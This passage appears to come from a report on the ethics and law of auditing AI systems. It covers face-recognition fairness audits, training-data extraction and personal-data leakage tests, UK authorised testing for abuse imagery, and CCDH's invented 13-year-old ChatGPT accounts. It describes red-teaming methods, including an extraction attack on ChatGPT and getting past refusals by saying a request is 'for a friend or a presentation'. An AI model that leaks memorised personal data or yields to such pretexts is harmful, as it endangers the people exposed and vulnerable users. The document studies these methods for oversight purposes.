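The audits did bring benefits. Earlier audits had criticised Microsoft's and Amazon's gender classifiers, which now had gaps of only 0.25 and 0.5 percentage points between their best and worst groups. Clarifai's, which nobody had audited publicly, had a gap of 19 points. But Microsoft and Amazon still had gaps of about 29 points in guessing age, so companies may fix mainly what auditors measure. Raji and colleagues add that gender classification can harm transgender people even when it is accurate on average. A review board that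 counted a smaller error gap as a benefit would also have to ask whether anyone should use the product.

An American board would probably have had little to review in either audit. The portraits and celebrity photographs were public, so they were not private information under limb (ii), and nobody interacted with the people in them.

### Where the faces come from now

The largest audits use government photographs. NIST, the US standards agency, runs an ongoing programme in which companies submit their software and NIST tests it on its own computers. For a 2019 report on demographic differences, it used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. These people had little choice about being photographed and no say in whether their photographs were used in the test. According to the report, NIST's research-protections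 office reviewed the project and decided it was not human-subjects research.

That decision is defensible if NIST's researchers received the images without names and could not readily find out whose they were. It gets harder to defend as face search improves, because a search can now match a face to a name. This is a good reason for the agencies to update the meaning of "identifiable" at their next regular review.

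Other organisations pay people who agree to take part. Meta's second *Casual Conversations* dataset (2023) contains videos of 5,567 paid participants in seven countries. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark* (2025) has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants agreed to this use and can withdraw. They also described themselves, so strangers did not have to guess their ancestry.

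Paying volunteers to be photographed is much better ethically, and it shows that face audits can obtain consent, except when they audit celebrities. It costs more than scraping and produces smaller datasets, limited to people willing to be photographed for money. It can also attract more regulation. A federally funded university team that recruited volunteers and recorded their ancestry would be interacting with them and collecting information about them, so limb (i) would apply, whereas a team that downloaded strangers' public photographs might need no review.

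### How many people a fairness test needs

A fairness test can need data on a lot of people, which sits badly with data minimisation. Standard statistics gives a rough figure. Suppose a program's true error rate is p₁ in one group and p₂ in another. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, so if the two groups had equal error rates, the test would wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, so the test would detect a real difference of the given size four times out of five. The term in square brackets measures how much chance affects the results, and the last term is the square of the gap between the two error rates.

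For error rates of 10 and 5 percent, the bracketed term is 0.1375 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so the auditor needs about 430 people per group. For 10 and 8 percent, the bracketed term rises only to 0.1636 but the squared gap falls to 0.0004, so the auditor needs about 3,200 per group. An audit with four groups, like the two early ones, would need about 1,700 people in the first case and 12,800 in the second. Each further characteristic, such as age or disability, multiplies the number of groups and adds another sensitive fact about everyone in the test.

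Adding people from a large group can only partly make up for a shortage in a small one. If the smaller group has the 10 percent error rate and the larger the 5 percent rate, even an unlimited number of people from the larger group would only reduce the number needed from the smaller one from 430 to about 280. Minorities therefore have to supply a larger share of their members, as the celebrity audit found.

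Audits also need far more people as products improve and the gaps between groups shrink. By the same formula, fewer than twenty people per group would have been enough to detect the largest gap in *Gender Shades*, although the formula is only rough for samples that small. The celebrity audit had 400 photographs per group, so Microsoft's gap of 0.25 points in gender classification was a difference of one picture. Each group's photographs also showed only 20 people, and several pictures of one person provide less information than pictures of different people. Sony's benchmark averages about 24 people per country, too few to compare most countries with each other.

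Data minimisation is in tension with fairness testing here but does not strictly contradict it. The legal duty allows auditors to collect the data their purpose requires, so an auditor who can show that a test needs 3,200 people may collect data on that many. The same calculation gives the auditor a reason not to collect more. A test with too few people is harder to justify, because it exposes them to some risk and probably won't answer the question.

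*A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) suggests choosing the evaluation with the highest expected value of information gained, minus ethical harm and cost. Ethical harm is a weighted sum of different kinds of harm, such as those to privacy and fairness. Applied to a face audit, this explains why larger samples eventually stop being worthwhile. An auditor who wants to detect a gap half as large needs roughly four times as many people, so the privacy risk grows much faster than the precision. The framework does not set the weights, and Gupta and colleagues warn that a total can hide who suffers the harm. An audit's score would stay the same if the same total harm fell entirely on a small minority.

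### What the EU AI Act permits

The GDPR forbids organisations to process especially sensitive data, including data on racial or ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. A company could therefore take a legal risk by recording people's race to check its hiring software for racial bias. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created a narrow permission for such checks, but only for providers of "high-risk" systems. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) gives recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement as examples of high-risk uses.

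In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a. It took effect on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the company must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
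3. Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

The amendment also extends the permission to companies that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The preamble's reason is that bias can do serious harm outside the high-risk category, for instance in software that assesses applications for public permits. According to the National Law Review, two EU data-protection bodies recommended while the proposal was under discussion that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary and that the law clearly define its scope.

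Most of the six conditions would be familiar to a review board, and the first resembles the Common Rule's third condition for a waiver of consent. But no committee has to approve the processing beforehand, and the company judges for itself what is strictly necessary. According to Meding, the AI Act does not define "bias", and the amendment did not add a definition. The law therefore leaves unclear whether a company may collect enough data to detect a gap of two percentage points or only enough to detect a gap of five. Detecting the larger gap requires data from about a seventh as many people.

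The new article suits internal testing better than outside audits. It names providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system), but not independent auditors. The fourth condition may even stop a company from showing auditors its data, unless they can work inside the company on its behalf, which the text leaves unclear. A university team would have to rely on explicit consent or on the GDPR's separate research exception. The duty to delete the data protects the people in it but makes the test hard to repeat.

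### Testing whether a model repeats personal data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text. That text contains millions of pieces of personal information, according to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), and many training datasets come with no record of it. Models memorise some passages and can repeat them word for word. A leakage test measures how often this happens and how much of the repeated text is personal.

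In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested open models and the version of ChatGPT then in use. They recovered memorised text from all the main kinds of model they tried, and generally recovered more from larger models. From ChatGPT they obtained more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. Standard tests had made ChatGPT look much safer than other models because its later training had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

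The team searched 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs for personal information such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays. It found memorised personal information in 16.9 percent of them. These outputs came from a deliberate attack, so the figure does not describe ordinary conversations.

A model can also invent a plausible phone number, so the researchers had to check that the details were real. They compiled about nine terabytes of public web text, similar to what the model had probably trained on, and looked for exact matches. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8 percent really did. The method misses some cases. When the team searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, it found 150, while matching against the compiled text had found only 70.

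The researchers published the hundred longest memorised passages but redacted sensitive details such as phone numbers and email addresses. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) had likewise hidden a real person's contact details in its main example. Nasr and colleagues followed the usual practice in computer security of giving a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. According to their summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, they realised on 31 July 2023 that ChatGPT was repeating training data, sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November. They also sent drafts to the makers of other models they had tested.

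The researchers acted responsibly towards the developers. Their statement on ethics and disclosure does not mention the people whose details they had recovered. The redaction protected these people, but they were not notified. Computer security has a well-established routine for warning companies, but no comparable one for warning the people whose details are in the data.

### The newest results

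Leakage is harder to measure than the early studies suggested. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that many apparent leaks are guesses. If a prompt contains a person's name and employer, a model can often work out the email address without having memorised it. They tested older multilingual models in 32 languages and found that correct answers came almost entirely from prompts that gave away much of the answer. In many phone-number cases, the prompt already contained most of the digits. Without such clues, the models recovered almost no personal data.

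Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, took that objection into account and still found leakage. They used the emails of Enron, an American energy company, which a federal regulator released during an investigation. They discarded every address that followed a common pattern based on the person's name, and tested three newer models on 200 of the rest. They then trained the models further on factual questions that contained no personal data. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, produced 31 of the 200 addresses before this training and 74 after it. As a check, the researchers also included 100 invented addresses, and none of the models produced any of them.

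These figures are at the high end because the researchers gave each model several attempts and reported results from the stage of training with the best recall. The study also covers only one kind of data from one company. Still, the models probably did not guess the addresses, because they were invented. The two papers are compatible, since Luo and colleagues tested smaller and older models, and the effect that Zhang and Mireshghallah found was strongest in their largest model.

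In the second study, the models refused requests about as often as before, or only slightly less, and did about as well on a general knowledge test, so a developer who relied on those two checks before a release would miss the change. Developers may therefore need to repeat leakage tests after each round of training, which means using real people's details again. They also can't test only the details that appear most often in the training data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models given further training on a specialised dataset, how often a detail appeared in the data was a poor guide to whether the model would leak it.

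### Is information from the web still private?

Much of what a model repeats is not private in the Common Rule's sense. A plumber who puts a phone number on a business website expects strangers to read it. But if a hacker publishes a clinic's records, the information may still be private, because the patients gave it for treatment and could reasonably expect it to stay confidential. The regulation's wording also suggests that publication does not always end privacy, since its exemption for secondary research covers "identifiable private information" that is publicly available.

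The patients in the stolen records could therefore be human subjects under limb (ii), but research on the records would probably still be exempt because anyone can download them. The exemption is a poor rule for stolen records because it depends on whether the information is public now, regardless of how it became public.

Whether the exemption applies is less clear when the original page has disappeared but the model can still reproduce its contents. If only a new kind of attack can extract the information, a board should not accept that it is publicly available just because anyone can use the model. The evaluator would be relying on their own discovery to claim the exemption. The method of Nasr and colleagues gives better support, because every confirmed match appeared in text that other people could also obtain. Unmatched outputs are harder to judge. Some are invented, but others may come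 from sources the researchers did not have, and those could include the most sensitive material. A team has to obtain both kinds before it can tell them apart.

European law raises a similar question about whether the model itself holds personal data. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) describes a July 2024 paper in which Hamburg's data-protection regulator argued that a language model holds none, partly because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) argues that a learned fact about an identifiable person is personal data if someone could recover it by reasonably likely means. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said the question should be decided case by case, and that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance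 of extracting those data is insignificant. A leakage test therefore provides evidence of whether the GDPR applies to a model, which gives regulators a strong reason to want such tests.

### Does the test create a new harm?

One argument for testing models for leaked personal data is that a model would leak the same details to anyone who attacked it, and a test may lead the developer to fix the fault. The harm can also be slight. *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT*, a New York Times reporter's article reprinted in the Oman Observer, describes how researchers obtained his address and those of more than 30 colleagues from one of OpenAI's models. "My email address is not a secret," he writes, though he worries that the same weakness could reveal more sensitive details.

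Checking which personal details in a model's output are real can make the output more dangerous. The raw output mixes real details with invented ones, and an evaluator who confirms the real ones produces a list that would be far more useful to a stalker or fraudster. Combining scattered facts about a person also adds risk, even when each is already public. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines how AI models can assemble such facts into profiles.

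The extra harm therefore depends mostly on what the evaluator does after the check. A team needs the real details while it looks for matches, but can then keep a count by type and delete the rest. Zhang and Mireshghallah followed much of this advice. They acknowledged that the Enron employees had not consented, treated the addresses as sensitive although they were public, and published only totals. They also withheld their list of 200 people and the retrained models. Their statement does not mention an IRB, but the Common Rule probably did not require IRB review, because the support they acknowledge came from private organisations.

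Telling people that a model has leaked their details is harder to reconcile with data minimisation, because the team must keep those details long enough to contact the people affected. The reporter learned of the leak because one of the researchers wrote to him. Writing to people individually seems reasonable when there are only a few dozen of them, or when the information could put someone in danger. For thousands of business email addresses, notices would probably do more to alarm people than to protect them.

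### What the substitutes cost

The most obvious way to avoid using real people's data is to invent records. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a dataset of fictional people to test whether a model could really forget private information. The researchers knew exactly what the model had learned, so they could measure what remained. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) used only synthetic data and public benchmarks.

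A test with invented personal records works only if the model has trained on them. A developer can plant them before training, but an outside auditor can't plant them in a finished model. The test also measures only how well the model remembers the planted records, and real records may appear more or less often in the training data or be surrounded by different text. The test can therefore show that a model is able to leak records, but not whether it leaks any real person's details.

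Invented details also have to look real. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of AI agents' memory, planted private facts that could each be traced, if leaked, to a single fictional owner. The researchers avoided stock placeholders, such as phone numbers beginning with 555, because a capable agent would recognize from them that it was in a test. But a realistic phone number may belong to someone, so evaluators should check that it doesn't before using it.

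Programs that generate synthetic faces are trained on real photographs, often without the subjects' consent, and may depict some groups less accurately than others. If face-recognition software fails on a synthetic face, the auditor can't easily tell whether the software or the image caused the failure.

Hashing turns data into a fixed-length code that is hard to reverse. A developer could hash the email addresses in its training data and give an auditor only the codes. The auditor's program would hash each address the model produced and count the matches. The model's raw output would still need protection.

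Hashing detects only exact matches. If a model writes "at" instead of the @ sign in an email address, the code changes completely, so the program would miss a leak that any reader would recognise unless it standardised the text first. Nasr and colleagues used a language model to find such garbled addresses. Hashing also protects phone numbers poorly, because a computer can quickly hash every possible number and compare the codes, although using a secret key makes this much harder. Ordinary hashing doesn't work for comparing faces, because two photographs of the same person produce unrelated codes.

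A secure enclave is a controlled computing environment where approved programs can analyse sensitive data but only checked results can leave. Because the tests use real data, their results are more valid than those from the other substitutes. NIST's face tests work similarly, because companies submit their software and do not receive the photographs. This also prevents companies from training their software on the test photographs. Raji and colleagues feared that such training would make their own public dataset obsolete.

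When test photographs are kept private, outsiders can't check them for wrong labels or repeat the test elsewhere. The software a company submits may also differ from what it sells. In an enclave run by the company, the company chooses which data and which version of the model the auditor sees. Enclaves also often withhold results for very small groups, since an error rate for three people may reveal something about each of them. The auditor may then get no results for the small minorities that the software serves worst.

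## Testing for illegal images: the UK's authorised testers and US legal risk

Testing whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material may itself be a crime, unlike testing for leaked phone numbers, which can intrude on people's privacy but is usually legal. The direct method is to prompt the model for such images and see whether it ever produces one. Each time it does, the tester has made an illegal image and probably possesses it too.

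An institutional review board can do little about the legal risk to testers in the United States. On a strict reading of the Common Rule, a test that studies only a model needs no review. If the model produced an image of a recognisable child, a board might decide that the child was a human subject under limb (ii) of the rule's definition, but the board's approval would be no defence to a criminal charge. The UK has decided to authorise testers, while the United States has no comparable scheme.

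### The children in the images

Some AI-generated child sexual abuse images are based on real children. According to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet*, offenders customise ordinary image models by training them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, found a web page with links to models customised to depict 128 named victims. Anyone who tests one of those models may create new images of a child when images of that child's abuse are already circulating online.

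Ordinary models can have a similar problem. Mithani (2025) writes in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that many generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training data included pictures of real abuse. It is hard to tell how much the pictures of any one child influenced a given output. But the children in those pictures are bystanders to the test who can't consent to it and will almost certainly never hear of it.

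In Partnership on AI's *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Stanford researchers argue that this material does harm as soon as it is created, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when shared. If they are right, a tester can't prevent the harm by keeping the images private. The claim is most convincing for images of a real child, and weaker for images of an invented child that the tester deletes at once, where the main harm is to whoever had to look at them.

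In either case, testers should make as few images as possible, and a good test of a safe model may make none. Suppose a model wrongly complies with a fraction p of illegal requests. The chance that it refuses n requests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row is about 5 percent, so a tester who sees that many can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. This assumes that the test requests resemble what offenders would try. A tester who stops at the first illegal image creates only one before the developer tries to fix the fault, but the developer has to repeat the test after every fix.

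### Limits on what testers see

People who provoke chatbots into writing abuse can find the work distressing, and pictures of child abuse are likely to be more distressing. The IWF placed 65 percent of the AI-generated videos it assessed in 2025 in the most severe legal category. Offenders made those videos. A tester would not need to seek out such extreme material, but a model may produce it anyway.

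The most effective protection is to have software check the images first. The UK Government's factsheet describes such a system at the border, where officers can scan a traveller's phone for abuse images. If the scan finds one, the officer gets an alert but does not see the picture. This works because the software compares files with a police database of known images. A newly generated image won't match anything in the database, so a tester would need a classifier that detects abuse images from their content, and classifiers make mistakes.

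Someone therefore has to check at least a sample. Sensible protections would include small, blurred or black-and-white images, short sessions, and the right to stop without losing pay. It also matters who does the checking. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* criticises the AI industry for often outsourcing what it calls red-teaming to contractors in developing countries. A company with permission to test could pass the worst of the work to people with little support, unless the permission named who may view the results.

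### The British testing defence

British law makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute child abuse images, including AI-generated ones. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025) that companies were therefore "legally blocked" from testing their models for such images or faced significant legal risk if they did. Developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

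Parliament addressed this problem in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. Testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to create illegal material, for example by examining a customised model found on an offender's computer. They may also check whether a technology could be used to create such material, for example by testing an ordinary image generator before its release.

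The offences listed in section 112 cover child abuse images, extreme pornography, and sharing or creating intimate images of adults without their consent. They also include possessing a guide to abusing children, so the defence can apply to tests of chatbots that produce only text. Hanson's example was advice on grooming.

The list omits two offences that the same Act creates. Section 106 makes it an offence to possess pornographic images of sex between relatives, and section 107 does the same for pornographic images of sexual activity where someone is or pretends to be under 16. An image model could produce either kind of image during a test. Neither offence was in force in the official text of 25 August 2026. Ministers can extend the list by regulation, and would be wise to add both offences before bringing them into force.

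Under section 111(4), the regulations may:

- attach conditions to an authorisation, or let the Secretary of State set them case by case;
- provide for authorisations and conditions to be changed, suspended or withdrawn;
- provide ways to enforce the conditions, including new criminal offences punishable by a fine;
- charge testers fees to cover the government's costs.

The Act does not itself require any particular condition, such as limits on viewing, secure computers, background checks or deletion, although the regulations could require all of these. The *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, which the Home Office published in November 2025, explains that the conditions are likely to be technical and will need to change as AI does. It justifies the power to create new offences by citing the risk that an authorised tester might seriously break the safety conditions.

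Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before ministers can make them. The Houses do not vote on individual testers, because the government regards each authorisation as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers the power to create the defence. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations by early December 2026, so a company or charity that runs such a test still has no new protection. The government had only proposed this power when Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* reported that it "has approved" charities and technology firms to carry out tests. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules to tackle child sexual* (2025) more accurately named the IWF as an example of an organisation that ministers could choose.

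The defence will matter more once sections 72 to 74 of the Act take effect. They make it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for generating child abuse images. These sections were not in force in August 2026 either. Once they are, a researcher who downloads an offender's customised model to study it could commit an offence before generating anything.

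The new offence has its own defences, including one for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A tester could argue that finding a model's weaknesses prevents crime, but would have to prove it in court after being charged. Authorisation would largely settle in advance whether the testing is lawful.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Section 111 permits testing but does not require developers to have their models tested. When the government announced the plan in November 2025, the NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that testing should be mandatory. The case for this is strong because a voluntary scheme will mostly attract companies that already care about the problem. An authorised tester could examine a publicly downloadable model without asking its developer, but would need the developer's help to test a private model before release.

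Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls in December for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. His argument concerned advanced AI as a whole and is less persuasive for abuse images, which many other countries also prohibit. A narrow duty to test, placed on companies that sell image and video generators, would be easier to defend, but it would have to wait for the regulations because the testing is still illegal.

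The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a US Senate bill introduced by John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would require companies to assess a chatbot's risks to children before letting children use it. It would also forbid companies to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that depicts child sexual abuse. The clause on risk assessments would require companies to consider academic research and data from actual use, but it does not protect them if they generate illegal images to find out what the chatbot can do. A careful company might therefore have to choose between doing a superficial assessment and taking a legal risk.

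### What testers risk in the United States

AI-generated child abuse images are generally illegal in the United States, and Mithani reported in September 2025 that no federal law protected companies or researchers who test whether AI models can produce them. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt such testing from their own possession laws, but this does not prevent federal prosecution. Federal law gives a narrow defence to people charged with possessing fewer than three images who promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. It was written for people who come across such material by accident, and it does not cover making the images.

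A recent court decision helps testers very little. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Anderegg*, the case of a Wisconsin man who had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic abuse images. According to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, the three judges unanimously held that the Constitution protects possession of such images at home if they do not depict a particular child. The judges relied on Supreme Court decisions from 1969 and 2002.

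A tester working in a company's office is not at home and can't be sure in advance that an image won't resemble a real child. Testers also make images, and The Daily Wire's *You Can't Be Charged For Possessing AI Child Porn, Court Rules* reports that the charges of producing and distributing the material are still pending. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain*, calls the ruling "narrow by design" and says the judge who wrote it invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the older cases.

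Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who co-wrote a 2025 report on AI-generated abuse material, told Mithani that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders have no such limits. Thorn, an American non-profit that builds child-protection technology, would do more of this testing if it knew which parts were legally risky, according to David Rust-Smith, an engineer there. Thorn currently has to send work to partners who are legally allowed to store and review abuse images, and waiting for their feedback slows it down.

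Thorn's account is good evidence that legal risk prevents some useful tests, but not of how many. Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that the Stanford researchers could not get interviews with companies that sell red-teaming services, and AI developers say little in public. Some testing does go on, since Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, though it did not describe how. Mithani mentions no prosecution of a well-meaning tester, so companies may be reacting more to legal uncertainty than to past prosecutions.

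Companies may also take a legal risk by not testing. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) argues that developers and researchers who provide a model can face criminal liability for helping others create abuse images.

### Pfefferkorn's safe harbour

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow law that would let companies test their models for abuse images without fear of prosecution. Sheயcompared AI testers with computer-security researchers in a New York Times opinion article, written after a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging researchers who break into systems in good faith to find flaws. According to Newser's summary of the article, she argued that the government had acted only after major Russian hacks and should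 not wait so long again.

The Justice Department could issue a similar public letter for AI testers without waiting for Congress, and a president could issue an executive order. Pfefferkorn points out that a later administration could withdraw either at any time. A letter would also give companies little assurance if prosecutors could still bring charges over past tests after the policy changed. Companies could instead make private agreements with the department, but each would have to negotiate its own.

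One objection is that offenders could pose as safety workers and claim immunity. Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to people a particular company employs or has under contract. That would exclude most impostors, but also academics and charities that test a model without the developer's agreement. A company could then decide who was allowed to look for failures in its models. The British power avoids this problem because ministers, not developers, choose the testers.

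Pfefferkorn says some people in Congress object that a safe harbour would help large technology companies that deserve punishment. This seems mistaken, since children would benefit from safer models whoever makes them, and immunity for tests need not extend to what a company releases. Pixel Envy agrees that the law should change but questions whether xAI wants to make Grok much safer. This is a stronger doubt, because legal protection only helps companies that are willing to test.

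Congress seems to have come closest to a safe harbour with the *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), which the Senate passed in May 2026. It would shield approved cloud companies from civil claims and criminal charges when they store abuse images for a police agency under contract and meet security requirements. Another bill would protect companies that look for abuse images in their training data. Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training data* reports that the protection would depend on following new guidelines and acting in good faith. Both bills rest on the premise that well-meaning organisations sometimes need immunity to handle this material, and a law for testers could follow the same pattern.

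### Tests that avoid making the images

Developers can assess whether a model is likely to be able to produce sexual images of children without generating any. Thorn suggests that a model probably has this ability if it can depict children and can also depict adult nudity. Testers can check for each of these separately using lawful images. The obvious remedy is to remove either images of children or adult nudity from the training data.

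Early research suggests that filtering training data is an unreliable remedy. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, works with a team that tested it on harmless subjects. After the team automatically filtered out about 94 percent of the training images for a concept, such as pictures of children, the model could still combine concepts to produce an image of a child wearing glasses. These preliminary results suggest that developers can't assume that a model trained on filtered data is safe.

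Developers also learn little about safeguards from the indirect test. Many general-purpose image models can draw children, and some can draw nude adults, so safety depends on whether their filters stop the combination. A developer can switch off the image generator and test the filter that reads requests. This shows which requests get through, but not whether the generator would have produced something illegal or whether a second filter would have caught it. Indirect tests are a good place to start and reduce the number of direct tests a developer needs, but they can't replace direct tests altogether.

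### How a licence differs from an IRB's approval

An IRB decides as a committee, one study at a time, whereas under the British Act a minister authorises a person or organisation, possibly for many tests. Section 111 does not require the minister to consult an ethics committee or publish the list of testers. But the minister can give testers essential protection from conviction, which an IRB can't. Ministers could make an ethics committee's approval a condition of authorisation.

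An IRB considers only risks to human subjects, so it would have no risks to weigh if it decided that a test had no subjects. The Act doesn't list factors for ministers to weigh, so they may consider the children depicted, the staff who view the images and the danger of a leak, but they don't have to. The regulations should list all three as factors to consider.

The difference is greatest after the test. Researchers normally keep their data so others can check the results, and an IRB asks mainly whether they will store it safely. Keeping abuse images, however, would prolong the harm to any real child they depict. An earlier version of the British clause expressly mentioned the "retention of information", according to the UK Government's memorandum, but section 111 does not. The regulations will have to specify how soon testers must delete an image and whether they may first show it to the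 developer who has to fix the fault.

A second authorised tester could check the findings by repeating the test, so the first tester would need to keep only the number of failures, the model version and the requests that caused the failures. Those requests would be nearly as dangerous as the images, because anyone who obtained them could make more images. Ministers, unlike an IRB, can consider such later misuse, and could require secure storage of the requests as a condition of the licence.

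## Outside auditors who pose as users

Unlike Britain's authorised testers, who will work with a minister's permission, most outside auditors work without anyone's permission. A company that expects bad publicity has little reason to give it. Some auditors open test accounts under invented identities and record how the system treats such users, which usually breaks the company's terms of service. Others collect what a system has already posted in public, which requires no deception but may leave them holding degrading pictures of real people.

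### Three invented 13-year-olds

*Fake Friend* (2025), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), tested whether ChatGPT protects vulnerable teenagers. CCDH opened accounts for three invented American 13-year-olds: a girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each and used them in recorded conversations of up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by saying that the request was for a friend or a presentation.

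The study's best-known figure, that 53 percent of replies were harmful, comes from a second test that did not use the accounts. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model. They marked 638 of the 1,200 replies as harmful, meaning that the reply could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

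This percentage is weaker evidence about children than it seems. Only one of the 60 prompts gives an age, and CCDH's account of its method does not mention telling the API that the user was 13. Repeating each prompt 20 times also added little, because only 36 prompts ever produced a harmful reply, and those must have done so almost 18 times out of 20 on average. The result therefore depended mostly on which questions the researchers chose. Some asked for obviously dangerous help, while others, such as which foods relieve stress, have harmless answers. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) similarly criticizes test accounts in general, because nobody can tell how far their results apply outside the test without a comparison with real users.

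The recorded conversations are more persuasive. They show that a user with an account registered to a 13-year-old could get a suicide plan in just over an hour, and one such case is enough to show that the safeguards can fail. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans. CCDH was right to count such replies as harmful.

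No teenager took part, which is the main ethical advantage of using a test account. Asking depressed children to try the same prompts would have been indefensible. CCDH also turned off the setting that lets OpenAI train on conversations, so its invented conversations should not have affected later models.

CCDH was less careful about publication. After a warning and a list of helplines, it printed all 60 prompts and a suicide note that ChatGPT had written. Guidelines for journalists generally advise against printing suicide notes or describing methods. CCDH could have given the full transcripts to regulators and published only a summary.

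### Why deceiving a company is different

Social scientists used false identities long before chatbots existed. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) describes an American study from the early 1970s in which pairs of testers visited 25 apartment houses and told the same story at each. About 80 percent of the white couples were told an apartment was available, compared with fewer than half of the minority couples. The people showing the apartments had not consented, and the testers wasted their time. Telling them about the study afterwards could have upset them or exposed them to legal trouble. Researchers generally accept such studies because the risk is small and discrimination is hard to prove any other way.

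CCDH deceived OpenAI about a customer's age. OpenAI is not a "living individual", so it can't be a human subject under the Common Rule. It also can't feel humiliated or betrayed, as a Reddit user might after confiding in one of the Zurich bots. An accurate report of ChatGPT's responses to a test account may lose the company customers, but the Belmont principle of respect for persons was not meant to protect a company from that.

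Christian Sandvig, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that audits do large platforms so little harm that researchers' right to carry them out should be uncontroversial. Urman and colleagues think this overlooks other people an audit can affect. A fake job application can waste a recruiter's time, and test accounts on a social network add views and likes that may change what real users see. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) therefore used few automated accounts, concentrated on videos that were already popular, and reversed what it could afterwards.

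Chatbot audits have fewer side effects because each conversation is separate. But if a company has staff who review alarming conversations, they could spend time on an invented suicidal child instead of a real one. An auditor should find out who might respond to the test and, if necessary, tell them afterwards that it was a test.

### Counting Grok's images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. A man could reply to a woman's picture with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered image. Because these posts were public, auditors could see this happening without test accounts.

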